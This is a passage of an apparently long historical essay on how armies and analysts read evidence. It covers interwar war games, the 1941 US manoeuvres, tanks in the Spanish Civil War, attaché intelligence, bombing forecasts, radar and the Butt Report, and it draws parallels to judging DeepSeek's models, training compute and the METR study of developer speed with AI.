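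The critics also had a reason for their view, because French commanders expected the Germans to halt at the Meuse until they had brought up heavy artillery and ammunition, which would give French reserves time to arrive. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) notes that the approaches from the Ardennes had the lowest priority for defence. The French were taking a risk on their reserves arriving in time, as well as on the forest slowing the Germans.

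Gamelin then committed the reserves elsewhere, and his plan to advance into Belgium left the army without a significant reserve against an attack further south. *Trying Not to Lose It* argues that if French doctrine was a handicap in battle, the plan had to be watertight, and it was not. Armée de Terre's *Entrainement armee francaise pendant l'Entre deux guerres* (2019), a French Army study, objects that treating the army's poor training as unimportant next to the flawed plan overlooks how great a risk the Germans took in attacking through the Ardennes. Prételat's exercise had shown how little time the French would have to correct a mistake.

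German generals made the same assumption about artillery. In a map exercise at Koblenz on 7 February 1940, they played through the attack through the Ardennes. Heinz Guderian, who would lead the tanks at Sedan, recalled in his memoirs that he proposed crossing the Meuse on the fifth day. General Franz Halder, chief of the Army's general staff, called the idea senseless and wanted the tanks to wait for the infantry and make a combined attack on the ninth or tenth day. They disagreed again in a second exercise a week later.

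| Who | Day on which the Germans would cross the Meuse |
|---|---|
| Prételat, 1938 | Fourth |
| Guderian, February 1940 | Fifth |
| Halder, February 1940 | Ninth or tenth |
| What happened in May 1940 | Fourth |

The account of the February games comes from a participant who turned out to be right, so it calls for some caution, as does Okumiya's story of the dice before Midway. Still, the games could not settle the disagreement, because nobody knew whether aircraft could replace heavy guns long enough for infantry to cross a defended river in rubber boats. On 13 May the German air force bombed the French positions for hours, and the infantry were able to cross.

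The German games did help settle whether to attack through the Ardennes. The historian Ernest May emphasizes the role of Ulrich Liss, an intelligence officer who studied the French and British armies and played their side in the winter's games. Liss had the Allies move into Belgium and react slowly to the attack further south, as he believed they would. Halder had doubted the Ardennes plan but had adopted it by the end of February.

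Liss's moves also reflected what he already believed about Gamelin, so the games showed only that the plan would work if he was right. But his belief came from years of studying the French Army, and other officers could question it. The French arithmetic about guns and tanks was in a manual, where it was much harder to notice.

### Louisiana and the Carolinas, 1941

The fall of France convinced many American officers that they needed a way to stop tanks. General Lesley McNair, who ran the Army's training, favoured anti-tank guns, and thought the French and British ones had failed because they were too few, too weak and badly organized. In September 1941 the Army assembled 472,000 troops for manoeuvres in Louisiana, which McNair described as a "test of tank warfare and antitank defense", according to Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II*.

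U.S. Army General Headquarters issued its rule book for umpires, *Umpire Manual* (1941), in February under McNair's name. *Umpire Manual* stated that "combat progresses as does the infantry". Infantry could advance only with at least twice the defenders' firepower, and usually needed three or four times as much. When two sides met, umpires raised white flags, halted everybody and conferred. *Umpire Manual* defended the delay because manoeuvres otherwise moved faster than real fighting.

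These rules came from the First World War, and the manual cited war experience for its infantry losses. It cited none for its tank losses. When tanks charged a gun, the number it stopped depended only on the range at which it opened fire: three tanks at 500 yards or more, two at 300 and one at 150. Suppose that 20 tanks charge eight guns:

| Guns open fire at | Tanks stopped by each gun | Tanks lost | Tanks that reach the guns |
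|---|---|---|---|
| 500 yards or more | 3 | All 20 | 0 |
| 300 yards | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 150 yards | 1 | 8 | 12 |

In an exercise, the same tank charge can fail or succeed depending on how many tanks each gun is assumed to stop, regardless of the crews' skill. If a real gun could stop only one tank before the others reached it, an exercise that assumed three would repeatedly show guns defeating tanks.

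The manual also required tanks to reach an anti-tank gun to destroy it, on the grounds that guns were hard targets, that tank or artillery fire would destroy few of them, and that umpires could not practicably work out how many. So the rules counted a small loss as zero. They also listed the heavy machine gun as an anti-tank weapon. An undated correction removed most machine guns from the list of weapons that could stop a tank, and allowed mortars, cannon and foot soldiers to silence anti-tank guns.

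In Louisiana, guns frustrated the tanks almost every time. McNair saw "promise of marked success" in mobile anti-tank defence, but the evidence did not support the case for mobility. Gabel finds that the Army had formed three mobile groups to hunt tanks, yet only one of their battalions fought a major action against tanks in two weeks. The ordinary guns of the infantry divisions, which stayed more or less where they were, "destroyed" most of the tanks that were lost.

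The mobile groups did better in the Carolinas in November. Early on the 20th they attacked a tank regiment stranded behind their lines near Albemarle, North Carolina. The regiment had no infantry to clear the groups' guns, so its tanks charged them and lost. The regiment fell apart, and the divisional commander escaped in a light aircraft.

In one six-day exercise the two armoured divisions lost 844 tanks, 82 more than their authorised strength. This was possible because lost tanks returned to action overnight. Time's *Battle of the Carolinas* reported that the defenders had knocked out 200 on the first day. A commander who knows that his tanks will return in the morning can charge guns more freely than he would in war, so the total is a poor guide to wartime losses. The rule was meant to avoid wasting training time, much as the umpires had spared *Lexington* in 1929.

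General Jacob Devers, head of the Armored Force, said afterwards, "We were licked by a set of umpire rules." He was only partly right. Observers repeatedly reported that the tanks attacked in small groups without enough infantry, which better rules would not have fixed. The defeat at Albemarle was real in that the tanks were surrounded and alone, but the exercise could not show how much of the tank losses came from bad tactics and how much from the rules.

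McCue's definition of an experiment helps to explain what went wrong. It requires an event that can turn out in more than one way, and advance agreement on what each outcome would mean. The Army had already chosen its answer. On 18 August, before Louisiana, its planners proposed 220 anti-tank battalions for a force of 55 divisions, or about a quarter of its ground fighting units. In October a meeting in the office of General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved that ratio for planning. The War Department ordered the first 53 "tank destroyer" battalions on 27 November, six days before Marshall and McNair met the Secretary of War to discuss the lessons of the manoeuvres.

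McNair knew how to run a test that could produce unexpected results. In 1937 he directed field trials of a smaller infantry division, with three regiments instead of four, and the Army adopted the design in 1939. In 1941 the anti-tank programme was more urgent, and its supporters had no reason to look closely at the rules while they were winning.

The Armored Force did badly in the Carolinas manoeuvres, though the umpires made its performance look worse than it was. The exercise still changed minds within the force, which then gave its divisions more infantry for each tank and improved their ability to fight as mixed teams.

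The tank destroyers went through no such review. Creating the new battalions took from the divisions their own anti-tank battalions, which had done most of the anti-tank work in Louisiana. According to *Tank Destroyer History*, an official account, the board that began writing the tank destroyers' manual in January 1942 drew on the 1941 manoeuvres. The manual taught crews to seek out massed enemy tanks, as they had at Albemarle. *Fast Tanks and Heavy Bombers*, a review of David Johnson's history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarizes the conventional view that the Army failed to build heavy tanks that could face German ones because it lacked money. Faith in anti-tank guns also made such tanks seem less necessary.

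In combat the Germans seldom used the unsupported mass of tanks that the manual described. Gabel writes that American commanders largely abandoned the doctrine, and by 1943 its remaining believers at headquarters were "islands of faith surrounded by seas of doubt". Many commanders broke up the battalions and used them to support infantry, often with good results.

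## Evidence from abroad: foreign wars, attaché reports and rival AI models

Foreign wars tested weapons in real combat, where results did not depend on an umpire's ruling or a manual's assumptions. The Spanish Civil War showed whether guns stopped tanks whose crews were trying to stay alive. But foreign observers could not choose the conditions, saw only part of the fighting and had to guess how far it applied to their own armies.

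Armies had wasted this kind of evidence before. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, foreign observers of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 identified nearly every tactical lesson that mattered ten years later. One was that artillery should fire from behind cover at targets its crews could not see. Younger British gunners argued for this, but senior officers overruled them. At Le Cateau in August 1914, two British battery commanders moved their guns into cover. Brigadier General John Headlam, who had helped block the change before the war, ordered the guns back into the open.

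### Tanks in Spain

In July 1936 Spanish officers rebelled against the Republic. Germany and Italy sent men and weapons to the rebels, known as the Nationalists and led by General Franco, while the Soviet Union armed the Republic. In a 1999 article based on Soviet reports on the tank fighting, reposted by Weapons and Warfare, Steven Zaloga counts 331 Soviet tanks delivered over a year and a half. Of these, 281 were T-26s, thinly armoured light tanks meant to accompany infantry. In the winter and spring of 1937 the main Republican tank brigade seldom had more than 60 tanks, fewer than the Germans would later send against a single kilometre of French front.

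The Republicans also used their tanks badly. At Seseña, south of Madrid, the Soviet officer Paul Arman attacked with 15 tanks on 29 October 1936 without waiting for the Spanish infantry, who had never trained with tanks. His crews drove through the town, attacked the Nationalist rear and got out with the loss of three tanks, but the infantry could not fight their way in without them. At Brunete in July 1937, two anti-tank guns and two field guns stopped a tank battalion about 500 metres from its objective, and four more attacks failed. The Nationalists credited one gun, mounted in a church steeple, with knocking out a dozen tanks.

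Soviet advisers had higher hopes for their 50 BT-5s, fast tanks built to drive deep behind an enemy's front. On 13 October 1937, 48 of them attacked Fuentes de Ebro after a night march, with no reconnaissance and hardly any artillery. Two hours before the attack, the crews learned that infantry would ride on the outside of the tanks, which nobody had practised. Men fell off, and other tanks crushed some of them. Nobody had warned the Republican troops in the front trenches, who exchanged fire with their own side. The tanks then reached a drop of three or four metres and, beyond it, irrigated cane fields, where they bogged down under fire. The regiment lost 19 tanks.

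Suppose an officer in 1937 thought there was a 40% chance that a large tank force, with radios, artillery and trained infantry in vehicles, could break through a prepared front. A few dozen worn tanks without that support would probably fail either way, say 85% of the time if the large force could break through and 95% if it could not. Their failure should lower his estimate only to 37%. Success would be three times as likely if the large force could break through (15% against 5%), so it should raise his estimate to 67%. When an early version is badly handled, its failure is much weaker evidence about the mature version than its success would be.

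The Spanish Civil War was better evidence on narrower questions, such as the T-26's armour and engine life. The tank could not survive a hit from the German 37-millimetre anti-tank gun. Its engine needed a factory overhaul after 600 hours, but by mid-December 1936 Arman's company had run its tanks for more than 800 hours, and many were useless.

### What each army concluded

One British attaché warned that with a little skill anyone could use the war "to 'prove' any preconceived theory", and most interpretations of the tank fighting fit his warning.

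| Observer | View already held | Reading of the tanks in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| French Army | Tanks should advance with infantry, under artillery fire | Anti-tank guns had confirmed this |
| German Army | Large armoured forces could win battles | Small numbers and badly trained crews proved little |
| Soviet General Staff | Much the same as the German Army | Tanks had not shown their full potential and needed mass and artillery support |
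| Kliment Voroshilov, Soviet defence minister | Tanks belonged with infantry and cavalry divisions | Tanks struggled even on short missions, so cavalry should do more |
| Basil Liddell Hart | Britain should not send a large army to the Continent | Defence was the stronger form of war |
| J. F. C. Fuller | Tanks would dominate future battles | The terrain, crews and types of tank allowed no clear lesson |

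Liddell Hart lost some of his confidence in tanks, but that supported an argument he was already making. The German Army turned out to be right to continue with its tank divisions, and its officers were right that the war in Spain was weak evidence. But they had an obvious motive for thinking so, and their confidence rested on their own studies and exercises.

British officers had little reliable information about the war in Spain. In January 1937 the War Office called its figures for the two sides "largely a question of guesswork", according to Searle's *Ideology and Total War*. The Foreign Office opposed sending an official observer to Franco's forces, so the War Office relied on sympathetic visitors. One was Fuller, by then a member of the British Union of Fascists, who wrote propaganda for Franco as well as intelligence reports for London. Tom Wintringham, a Communist who had fought for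 the Republic, rejected the excuse that Spain was bad tank country and concluded that tanks would not replace infantry. He was right about that, but in October 1939 he wrongly predicted that determined infantry could halt a German armoured breakthrough in the west. Fuller's politics were good reason to distrust his account of the war, but his judgment of the tanks was among the sounder ones.

### Why the Soviet tank corps disappeared

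Dmitry Pavlov commanded the Republican tank brigade in Spain, then ran the Red Army's tank directorate and supported breaking up the army's large tank formations in November 1939. In the simple version of this story, the best known about Spain and tanks, his experience there had convinced him that large formations did not work.

The dates fit this account poorly. In 1938, after most of the Spanish tank fighting, the Red Army enlarged its four mechanized corps and renamed them tank corps. In their studies, its staff doubted that independent tank groups could break through prepared defences, but noted that large formations had not been tested in Spain. The Army broke up the corps only after it had marched into eastern Poland in September 1939 with 4,120 armoured vehicles, of which it lost 42 in combat and nearly a tenth to breakdowns.

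Stalin had meanwhile killed the doctrine's main defenders, including its chief architect, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who was shot in 1937. Pavlov's predecessor at the tank directorate was executed too. When Voroshilov, Stalin's old ally, proposed dissolving the corps, Pavlov had strong reasons to agree. In Spain he had never commanded much more than a battalion's worth of tanks, so he had no experience there of the formations he was helping to abolish. Zaloga accepts that Pavlov's failures in Spain contributed to his decision, but also gives weight to his fear.

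Mary Habeck's history of tank doctrine between the wars gives another reason to doubt that Spain decided the matter. According to the summary in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Storm of Steel*, she finds the German and Soviet doctrines identical in many respects. Both armies had men in Spain, so the fighting there cannot by itself explain why Germany kept its tank formations and the Soviet Union dissolved its own. After France fell in 1940, the Soviet leadership hurriedly ordered 29 new mechanized corps.

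The Red Army made its worst use of evidence from the Spanish Civil War on questions that the evidence could settle. Nearly every Soviet report included the complaint that tanks and infantry had failed to work together. Soviet tank officers blamed the Spanish infantry and assumed that their own would do better, but Soviet tanks and infantry had the same trouble in Finland in 1939–40 and against Germany in 1941. The Red Army also did little about breakdowns, and by June 1941 about 29% of its tanks needed rebuilding in a factory.

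A design team in Kharkov learned more. In early 1938 its members heard a veteran of the BT-5 regiment describe the fighting in Spain to the Military Council. The Army had asked for a modest improvement on the BT, but the designers decided that the next tank should carry a bigger gun and resist guns more powerful than those used in Spain. Their tank became the T-34, which outclassed the German tanks it met in 1941.

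### What American intelligence noticed and missed

In peacetime, armies and navies depended on their attachés. Juntunen (1990), in *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939*, counts 32 US Army attachés and assistants covering 46 countries in January 1938. They had no formal intelligence training, and in the larger capitals they almost needed a private income. The quality of reporting varied even within one embassy. Colonel Stephen Fuqua made at least 25 trips around Spain but reported little about weapons, while his air assistant, Captain Townsend Griffiss, questioned Soviet pilots and Spanish mechanics and sent home detailed technical accounts.

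Thomas Mahnken, a strategist at the US Naval War College, disputed older histories that treated the whole system as a failure. His *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002) examines nine cases in Japan, Germany and Britain. Forest's review of the book, *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (2003), lists some of the successes. Reports on German and British forces helped shape American tank units, and observers of Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft. But the Americans understood little about German air doctrine or missiles, and missed several Japanese innovations.

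Mahnken found that intelligence officers followed established weapons more readily than they searched for new ones. They also noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war more easily than ideas untested in combat. And they recognized an innovation more easily if their own service was exploring the same field than if it had ignored or rejected it.

The American response to the Japanese oxygen torpedo fits the last pattern. In 1940 an informant approached the American naval attaché in Tokyo with details of the Type 93, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air. It could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, whereas American crews usually fired their torpedoes from within 5. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), naval intelligence vouched for the source and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which designed the Navy's torpedoes, but the Bureau dismissed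 it. The Bureau believed that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use.

The Bureau had some grounds for doubt, because the US Navy and the Royal Navy had both tried oxygen and given up. But the Japanese had kept working on it until 1935, despite several accidental explosions. The Bureau was also comparing the report with an American torpedo that it had never properly tested. Before the war, the Bureau fired no production torpedo at a real target, and in 1942 American submarines discovered that theirs ran about ten feet too deep. Type 93s sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, often when the ships' captains thought they were out of range. Acting on the report would have taken little effort, since the Navy could have planned its night tactics for the longer range without building anything.

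American misjudgments of Japanese aircraft developed more slowly. Until the early 1930s, Americans could visit Japanese air stations and factories, where they saw an industry that copied foreign designs. Pyke, in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, shows that they still believed this after Japan had ended the visits and its engineers had begun designing their own aircraft. American observers attributed the G3M bomber, a Japanese design, to the German firm Junkers, or else to Heinkel with Junkers parts. They disagreed only about what it copied. Because they assumed that every new Japanese aircraft was a copy, they did not see a good one as evidence of good Japanese designers.

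American observers misjudged the Zero fighter through the same habit of mind. A captured Japanese bomber pilot explained that it was meant to dive on an enemy, climb away and dive again. He was describing the Japanese Navy's preferred tactics, but the Americans concluded that the aircraft could not turn well. In fact it was exceptionally agile. Pyke notes that the same observers, though wrong about the first months of the war, accurately described Japan's shortages of machine tools, skilled workers and reserve pilots, and correctly predicted that it could not sustain a long air war.

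### When the rival wants to mislead

While the Japanese hid their strength, the British Admiralty exaggerated its defences against submarines. Airminded's *Light and sound* summarizes a 1999 article in which the historian Joseph Maiolo traced how. The Admiralty hoped to persuade other countries that submarines were not worth building. It let the word asdic (sonar) circulate from 1929, and in 1932 the press reported a device that spelled "the doom of the submarine". In 1936 a minister told the Commons that Britain had an almost foolproof defence.

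The Spanish war threatened to expose the Admiralty's bluff about asdic. Italian submarines twice attacked British destroyers, which failed to sink any of them. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Navy, falsely told Parliament that there had been no submarine when HMS *Basilisk* hunted for one, and that asdic had not raised the alarm. German naval officers did not entirely believe the British claims, but Maiolo concludes that their expectations matched the image the Admiralty had cultivated, and their navy gave submarines too low a priority.

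This also hurt the Admiralty. Its planners overrated how well asdic could search the open sea, and they wrote in private much of what ministers were saying in public. The failed submarine hunts off Spain were rare evidence from real operations, but ministers had a reason to explain them away.

### Rivals who were not ahead

Fear can also make a rival look stronger than it is. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might follow. Many of the scientists who later built the American bomb believed they were racing Hitler. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort, partly because it would take too long to affect the war. Allied investigators found convincing proof that Germany had no such effort only in late 1944.

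Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when even a small chance of one justified a large effort, but it was no longer a reason to continue once the investigators had reported. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, while almost all his colleagues stayed.

The "missile gap" was a less excusable mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American officials expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within two to four years. They were largely estimating what Soviet factories could produce in an all-out effort. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest. In 1961, intelligence officers cut the figure drastically after studying satellite photographs. Daniel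 Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategy analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled that the Soviets had four missiles in place, while the United States had about forty.

Unlike the Admiralty's bluff, which had encouraged a rival to build less, Khrushchev's drove the United States to build more. Ellsberg realized that the new figure of four missiles also undermined the assumption behind his work, because a government bent on striking first would have built more than that. The number was therefore evidence about Soviet intentions as well as strength.

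### Judging AI models from outside

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised investors much as Japanese aircraft had surprised American pilots. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that approached the best American ones on many reasoning tests. A week later, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% in a day, losing nearly $600 billion in market value. Many investors had focused on the roughly $5.6 million cost of training V3, the model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had published that figure in December 2024 and noted that it covered only the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

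Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that week that V3 was roughly in line with the falling cost of training. His argument did not depend on trusting him, though he was a competitor and wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anyone who had followed the steady fall in costs could have expected a cheap, capable model from somewhere, but investors had been too confident that it would come from America.

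DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and test them directly, as American pilots did with a Zero fighter that the Navy salvaged from an Alaskan island in 1942. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and found them behind the best American ones, especially in software engineering and hacking. They were also much easier to persuade to comply with harmful requests. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, so his department had an interest in that interpretation, but other laboratories could download the same models and check the results. Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading American models.

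Closed models are harder to judge because outsiders can use them but not look inside. Analysts have often relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimate it from clues such as the company's chips and the model's abilities. Compute is an uncertain guide to ability because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

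A small error in estimating algorithmic progress can produce a large error in estimating compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a sixth each year, but an analyst thinks they cut it to a third. Working back from a model's ability, the analyst will overestimate its compute by a factor of two after one year and four after two. Legal thresholds based on compute can also miss capable models as methods improve. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so one of the most capable models in the world could fall below it.

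Outsiders may also underestimate a company's capabilities because a developer can keep a finished model private for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, tests of OpenAI's public models could establish only a minimum for the company's capabilities, and a rival government relying on them would have planned around outdated models.

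The belief in a missile gap began with estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and it ended when satellites photographed the launch sites. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but data centres are more like the factories than the launch sites. Photographs of them can help estimate what a developer could build, but an outside tester has to be allowed to run an unreleased model to find out what it can do.

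## Claims checked by measurement: bombing accuracy and AI at work

Belief in the missile gap ended once analysts could count launch sites in photographs. Nobody could check claims about strategic bombing that way between the world wars, and those claims produced the period's main false alarm. British and American air staffs argued that bombers would reach their targets whatever the defenders did, and that the damage would decide the next war.

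### A theory based on a few raids

Robertson's *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (1998) traces the British version of this belief to the First World War, especially two German daylight raids on London in June and July 1917. The public was outraged, the government panicked, and airmen concluded that bombing could break a country's will to fight. British defences eventually coped with the raids, at great cost, but the airmen gave this little attention.

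After the war the Royal Air Force (RAF) gained nearly all its operational experience by policing the empire, where it bombed rebels who had no aircraft. The Air Staff, the RAF's planning officers, took these successes as support for the bomber. But bombing would have worked against such opponents whether or not bombers could fight their way to Berlin, so the successes were almost no evidence that they could (a likelihood ratio near 1).

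The RAF also held large air exercises between 1927 and 1935. Many were officially tests of Britain's air defences, but the Air Staff thought the best defence was to bomb the enemy harder than the enemy bombed Britain, and used most of the exercises to test that idea. Robertson finds that the staff took the results as proof despite serious faults in the design. The staff hardly studied how bombers would reach a distant target intact or hit it. In the last two years before the war, nearly 500 bomber crews made forced landings after getting lost over Britain.

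The RAF did little to encourage doubt, since its independence rested partly on the theory. The entrance exam for its Staff College often asked about the correct use of air power, and the examiners' reports show that the answer they wanted was attacks on enemy morale.

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a senior figure in the coalition government, warned the Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. Baldwin was arguing for disarmament, but the RAF started from the same premise and wanted more bombers.

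### The casualty forecasts

British planners estimated bombing casualties by multiplying the expected tonnage of bombs by the expected casualties per ton. Across all the German raids on Britain in the First World War, bombs had killed or injured an average of about 16 people per ton. In the two daylight raids on London in 1917 the figure was over 100, partly because many people had not taken cover. The Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton.

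In 1937 British defence planners forecast 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in the first sixty days of a war, according to Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social policy. At 50 casualties a ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. In nearly six years of war, bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians, a tenth of the number forecast for the first two months. An estimate that multiplies tonnage by casualties per ton will be nine times too high if both numbers are three times too high.

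In 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the government to expect three to four million cases of panic and other nervous illness in the first six months, but no such wave came.

Acting on the forecasts did some harm. At the outbreak of war, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients to make room for air-raid casualties who did not arrive. Robertson adds that fear of a bombing war had a paralysing effect on British foreign policy in the years before the war. The forecasters were less wrong about what bombers could eventually do. British raids on Hamburg killed some 37,000 people in one week of July 1943, and in 1945 a single American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima.

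### The American case for unescorted bombers

The Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama trained many of the US Army's future air commanders. In the 1930s, its instructors taught that a modern economy depends on a few key industries, such as electric power, and that bombers flying high in daylight could hit them precisely. They thought the bombers could do without fighter escort by flying fast and protecting one another with their guns. Kenneth Walker, one of the instructors, argued that a well-planned and well-flown attack "will constitute an offensive that cannot be stopped".

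Walker and his colleagues had some evidence. In the early 1930s the newest American bombers were about as fast as the fighters in service, or faster, and fighters without early warning seldom caught them. But the bombers' lead came from better engines and all-metal construction, which designers would soon use in fighters too.

Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the same school, objected that the exercises gave the defenders no proper warning. At Fort Knox in 1933, a network of ground observers reported approaching bombers by telephone and radio, and the fighters intercepted them. Chennault had found the assumption that the case for the bomber depended on, but he did not persuade his colleagues. He retired in 1937, in poor health, and went to China to advise its air force.

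On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, far beyond the range of their escorts. Sixty of them, about 21%, did not return. At that rate, only about 3 crews in 1,000 would have survived a 25-mission tour of duty (0.79²⁵ ≈ 0.003). The bombers had reached the target, as Walker had predicted, but no air force could sustain such losses. The Americans held back from such deep raids until that winter, when long-range fighters could escort them.

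### Radar and the missing warning

Defenders needed early warning because fighters take time to climb. If a fighter of the mid-1930s needed 15 minutes to take off and reach the bombers' height, a bomber flying at 180 miles an hour would cover 45 miles in that time. Observers who could hear or see the bomber only 15 miles away would give the fighters 5 minutes' warning, so the defenders would have had to keep fighters in the air all day in case of a raid. In the RAF's summer exercises of 1934, most bombers reached their targets without meeting a fighter, even when the organizers told the defenders a good deal about the raids in advance.

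In January 1935 an Air Ministry scientist asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio expert, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he would pay for development. On 26 February Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van with a receiver in a field near the BBC's powerful transmitter at Daventry, and a bomber flew back and forth overhead. They followed its reflection on a screen to a distance of about eight miles.

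A detection range of eight miles was no use to a fighter pilot, but the experiment tested only whether an aircraft reflects radio waves strongly enough to detect. The signal moved in a way that matched the aircraft's flight, which was almost impossible to explain otherwise. By the end of the year Watson-Watt's team could detect aircraft at about 60 miles.

Henry Tizard, who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, saw that detecting bombers by radar at 60 miles would be of little use unless controllers could turn the detections into directions for pilots. Trials began in August 1936 at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. There was no chain of radar stations yet, so the organizers gave the controllers the bombers' positions as a radar station might have, and the controllers worked out a course and radioed it to the fighters.

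To find the fighter's course, Tizard suggested drawing a line from the fighter to the bomber and measuring the angle between that line and the bomber's course. If the fighter flies at the same angle to the line, from its own end and on the same side, the two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides. Aircraft of equal speed then reach the meeting point together, while a faster fighter arrives early and waits. If two aircraft start 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles, which takes about 13 minutes at 180 miles an hour.

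By 1937 the controllers in the Biggin Hill trials were bringing fighters to most of the bombers. The trials could not show that radar would work in war, because the organizers had simulated the radar, but they showed how much the defenders' earlier failures came from lack of warning. Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through was reasonable in 1932, but from 1937 any officer who knew about the trials had good reason to doubt it, at least in daylight.

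The RAF used radar to defend Britain but was slow to consider how German radar might threaten its own bombers. On 18 December 1939, 22 Wellington bombers flew in daylight and clear weather to the German naval base at Wilhelmshaven. German radar detected them, and 12 were lost. Losses in the early daylight raids ran as high as 50%, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and the head of Bomber Command, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, concluded that such losses would destroy the skilled crews he needed for the better aircraft to come. At night, crews dropping propaganda leaflets met few fighters but often got lost, and some crash-landed in neutral countries.

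### The Butt Report

By 1941 the British were bombing Germany almost entirely at night, and crews came back reporting success. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, check the reports. Some aircraft carried cameras that photographed the ground as the bombs fell. Butt compared 633 of these photographs from June and July 1941 with what the crews had claimed, and circulated his results on 18 August. Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

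Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than 75 square miles. He also left out the roughly one-third of aircraft sent that never attacked. For every 90 aircraft sent, about 60 recorded an attack and 20 of those came within five miles, which is 33% of the aircraft that attacked but only 22% of those sent. The last column below reduces each of Butt's other results by a third in the same way.

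| Conditions | Within five miles, of aircraft recorded as attacking | Within five miles, of all aircraft sent |
|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 | 22% |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 44% |
| Germany | 1 in 4 | 17% |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 | 7% |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 | 27% |
| New moon | 1 in 15 | 4% |

Both percentages are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. An officer trying to improve bomb-aiming would want the percentage based on attacking aircraft. Anyone deciding whether to build more bombers would need the one based on all aircraft sent, since those that turned back or got lost cost as much as the others.

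Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall result, because with 633 photographs, random variation would usually move a figure of one in three by less than four percentage points. The crews may still have reported honestly. A crew that could see little but darkness, haze and searchlights would report an attack whether or not it had found the right place, so its report was almost no evidence that it had (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

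Some senior officers disputed Butt's statistics. In September the Air Staff sent Churchill a plan based on the damage that German bombing had done to British towns. It proposed a force of 4,000 bombers to destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought such a force could win the war in six months. Churchill replied that it was "very disputable whether bombing by itself will be a decisive factor". The Air Staff had replaced a measurement of British accuracy with an estimate of German effectiveness, which was a poor substitute because London was much easier to find from bases in France than Essen was from England.

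War on the Rocks credits Butt's findings with shifting the campaign from damaging German industry directly to attacking the morale of its workers, by aiming at whole cities. The historian Richard Overy cautions against giving them so much weight. An order of 9 July 1941, nearly six weeks before Butt reported, had already directed Bomber Command to attack German transport and the morale of industrial workers. Some people in the RAF also knew that accuracy was poor. In December 1940, photographs of two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen that nearly 200 aircraft had reported attacking showed little serious damage. Overy's argument from the dates is persuasive, but the RAF could still have ignored its suspicions for longer if the prime minister had not been reading Butt's figures too.

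Bombers continued to miss their targets after Butt's results made the error known. Eight months later, in April 1942, bombing photographs from attacks on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen still rarely showed the target, according to the Government of Canada's official history of Canadian airmen in the bomber war. Accuracy improved later, with radio aids to navigation and specialist crews who marked targets for the other bombers.

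### Developers who thought they were faster

People who use AI can be as mistaken about their own results as bomber crews were. In early 2025 METR, the group that measures time horizons, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

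A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119, but the programmer remembered it taking about 80. Waiting for a model to write code may feel less tiring than writing it, and people find it hard to estimate how long they would have taken without AI.

The trial measured the effect of early-2025 tools, and METR has found it hard to update the result. In February 2026 it reported new data from late 2025. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. But many programmers kept certain tasks out of the trial because they would no longer do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger than its estimate. Butt's figures were also affected by the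 cases they left out, but in METR's data the omissions made the tools look worse.

### Grading AI as an employee

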